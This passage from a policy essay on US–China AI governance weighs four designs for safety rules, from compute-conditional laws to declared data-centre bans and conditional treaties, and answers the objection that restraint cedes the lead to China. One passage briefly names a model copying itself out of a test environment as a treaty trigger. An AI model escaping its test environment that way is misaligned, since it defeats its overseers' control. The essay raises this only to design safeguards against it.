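Governments could also settle the text before an emergency. The 1963 test ban took only eight weeks, partly because its draft was almost a year old. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel in late September 2026 but had not announced an alert threshold by mid-November. Almost half a doubling period had passed by then, even though the arrangement was modest.

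### Four ways to design the rule

Congress could write a law that becomes stricter when other countries match it. American developers would have to report incidents and test models from the first day, while a cap on training runs would take effect only when other states adopted the same cap. This approach resembles Osgood's step-by-step method, and it limits what the United States loses if no other country follows.

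A trigger like the Montreal Protocol's, set at two-thirds of world consumption, would not work for AI compute, because the United States could meet it alone. Since about 10 per cent of compute has gone to China, only a trigger above roughly 90 per cent would require China to join. It would be better to name China in the law. That would give Beijing a veto over the stricter American limits, but those limits would do the least good if China did not join.

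A second design would make access to American chips and models depend on equivalent rules in the buyer's country. The draft treaty goes further and would deny non-members any AI chips that inspectors do not monitor. Conditional access would probably work best on Gulf states, which want chips quickly and have fewer established rules to change. The EU already has its own law and would question why American officials should judge it. Countries that the AI Diffusion Framework treated as second-tier partners would also be wary of new American conditions.

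Under this design, the United States would have to change its policy toward China and specify which safety measures would qualify China for more chips, so that Beijing could gain something by complying. Chips are harder to take back than reactor fuel, because a buyer that breaks its promise keeps the ones it already has. Delivering them in small batches would reduce that risk.

A third possibility is a narrow ban on something both sides can see, as with atmospheric nuclear tests. For AI, governments could ban any undeclared data centre above a certain size, such as the 45 megawatts needed for the training run in the earlier example. Neither side would have to stop training models or show anyone its code. A developer could evade the ban by linking several smaller sites, so the definition of a data centre would have to count chips that work together as one site, as the draft treaty's does.

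The ban would leave most of the danger in place, just as the test ban allowed both countries to keep testing underground. The chip ban would be useful mainly for establishing where the chips are, information necessary for any later limit on training. It is also the only one of the four designs that China could check for itself with little trust in American institutions.

Leaders may prefer promises that nobody can check. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A satellite cannot show whether an officer weighed a computer's recommendation or approved it without considering it, so neither country could prove that the other had broken the promise. The promise may still help if both armed forces believe it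 serves them.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, including audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would run the system and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments would need to agree on who decides whether AI is too dangerous and what happens if it is, but they would not have to agree today that it is.

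A decision to pause a model would rest on tests that cannot yet certify safety. If American auditors wanted to pause a Chinese model, China would suspect a commercial motive, as the United States would if the roles were reversed. China also does not belong to the existing network of institutes. The treaty would need clear triggers, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment, because countries can agree on these more easily than on a general judgement of risk.

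The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested a smaller first step before the September talks. It urged the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, which would support both the incident channel and a later conditional treaty.

A federal law on reporting and testing, combined with a proposal for declared data centres, seems the most practical first step. It would place little burden on American developers, allied governments could copy it, and China could test American sincerity by checking the list of sites. It would not stop the United States or China from building a dangerous model.

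### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Trump argues that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, and he has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) similarly expect other countries to use any American limit to catch up or race ahead, with disastrous results for American security.

This objection is stronger the more a rule restrains developers. A 30-day review would use up only a small part of a lead of several months, and developers could keep training their next model during the review. A year-long halt could use up the whole lead. The objection is therefore strong against a unilateral pause and weak against tests and incident reports.

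China also could not speed up as much as it liked. The United States has acquired about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. Chinese developers may also depend partly on American progress, since the US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. If this is an important source of Chinese progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. Nobody outside the companies knows how important it is, and a pause long enough to find out would have serious drawbacks.

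Some people who fear AI want to slow its development while keeping the American lead. In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development for safety reasons and continued limits on chip sales to China. He added that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". In a paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead and should avoid "squandering our advantage". Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the chip controls hold back, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

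China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". This reaction was predictable because China, like the Soviet Union when it resumed nuclear tests in 1961, has reason to reject a limit that would keep it behind the United States.

Amodei could answer that a larger lead gives American developers more time to be careful, which is true, but it gives China no reason to be careful with its own models. An offer of more chips in return for data centre inspections would appeal more to Beijing but would shrink the lead, and American policymakers cannot avoid that trade-off.

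McBride and Thierer also argue that a treaty would harm the United States even if it were well written. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat, as states do when their security is at stake. They doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" or "fair" AI means, and they worry that foreign governments would use a treaty to weaken American protections for free speech. Monitoring would require access to models, data and code, which they think states and companies would refuse.

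The concern about cheating is strongest where nobody can check compliance. The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty, but it accepted a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which other countries could detect. This supports rules about large data centres more than promises about how models behave, because data centres are easier to check. The concern about free speech applies to broad treaties on values, but a limit on training compute or a duty to report stolen models does not require China and the United States to agree about fairness.

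Their argument about access is now partly out of date. They wrote in January 2025 that companies had refused to give safety institutes early access to their models. By mid-2026, five leading developers had agreed to government tests, and METR's work at Anthropic went further. But all of these inspectors came from the US or a close ally, and no government has yet shown that it would let a rival's inspectors in.

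A treaty's terms can also limit the damage if it fails. The 1963 treaty let either side withdraw, and an AI treaty could release the United States from its limits as soon as inspectors found an undeclared site. That protection depends on finding the site early, because a rival that made a year of progress in secret would keep what it had learned.

### Where each condition stands

| Condition | Status in December 2026 | Main reason |
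|---|---|---|
| Leverage over allies and companies | Met | They cannot buy enough comparable chips elsewhere |
| Leverage over China | Partly met | China needs the chips, but safety measures would not earn it any |
| Others gain by copying the rule | Partly met | Governments share a fear of terrorist misuse but not of losing control |
| Verification | Partly met | Outsiders can find large sites but cannot see what runs in them |
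| Timing | Unmet | Most past agreements took longer than five doublings |
| A rule others can read and rely on | Unmet | Congress has passed no law, and the federal review framework is secret |
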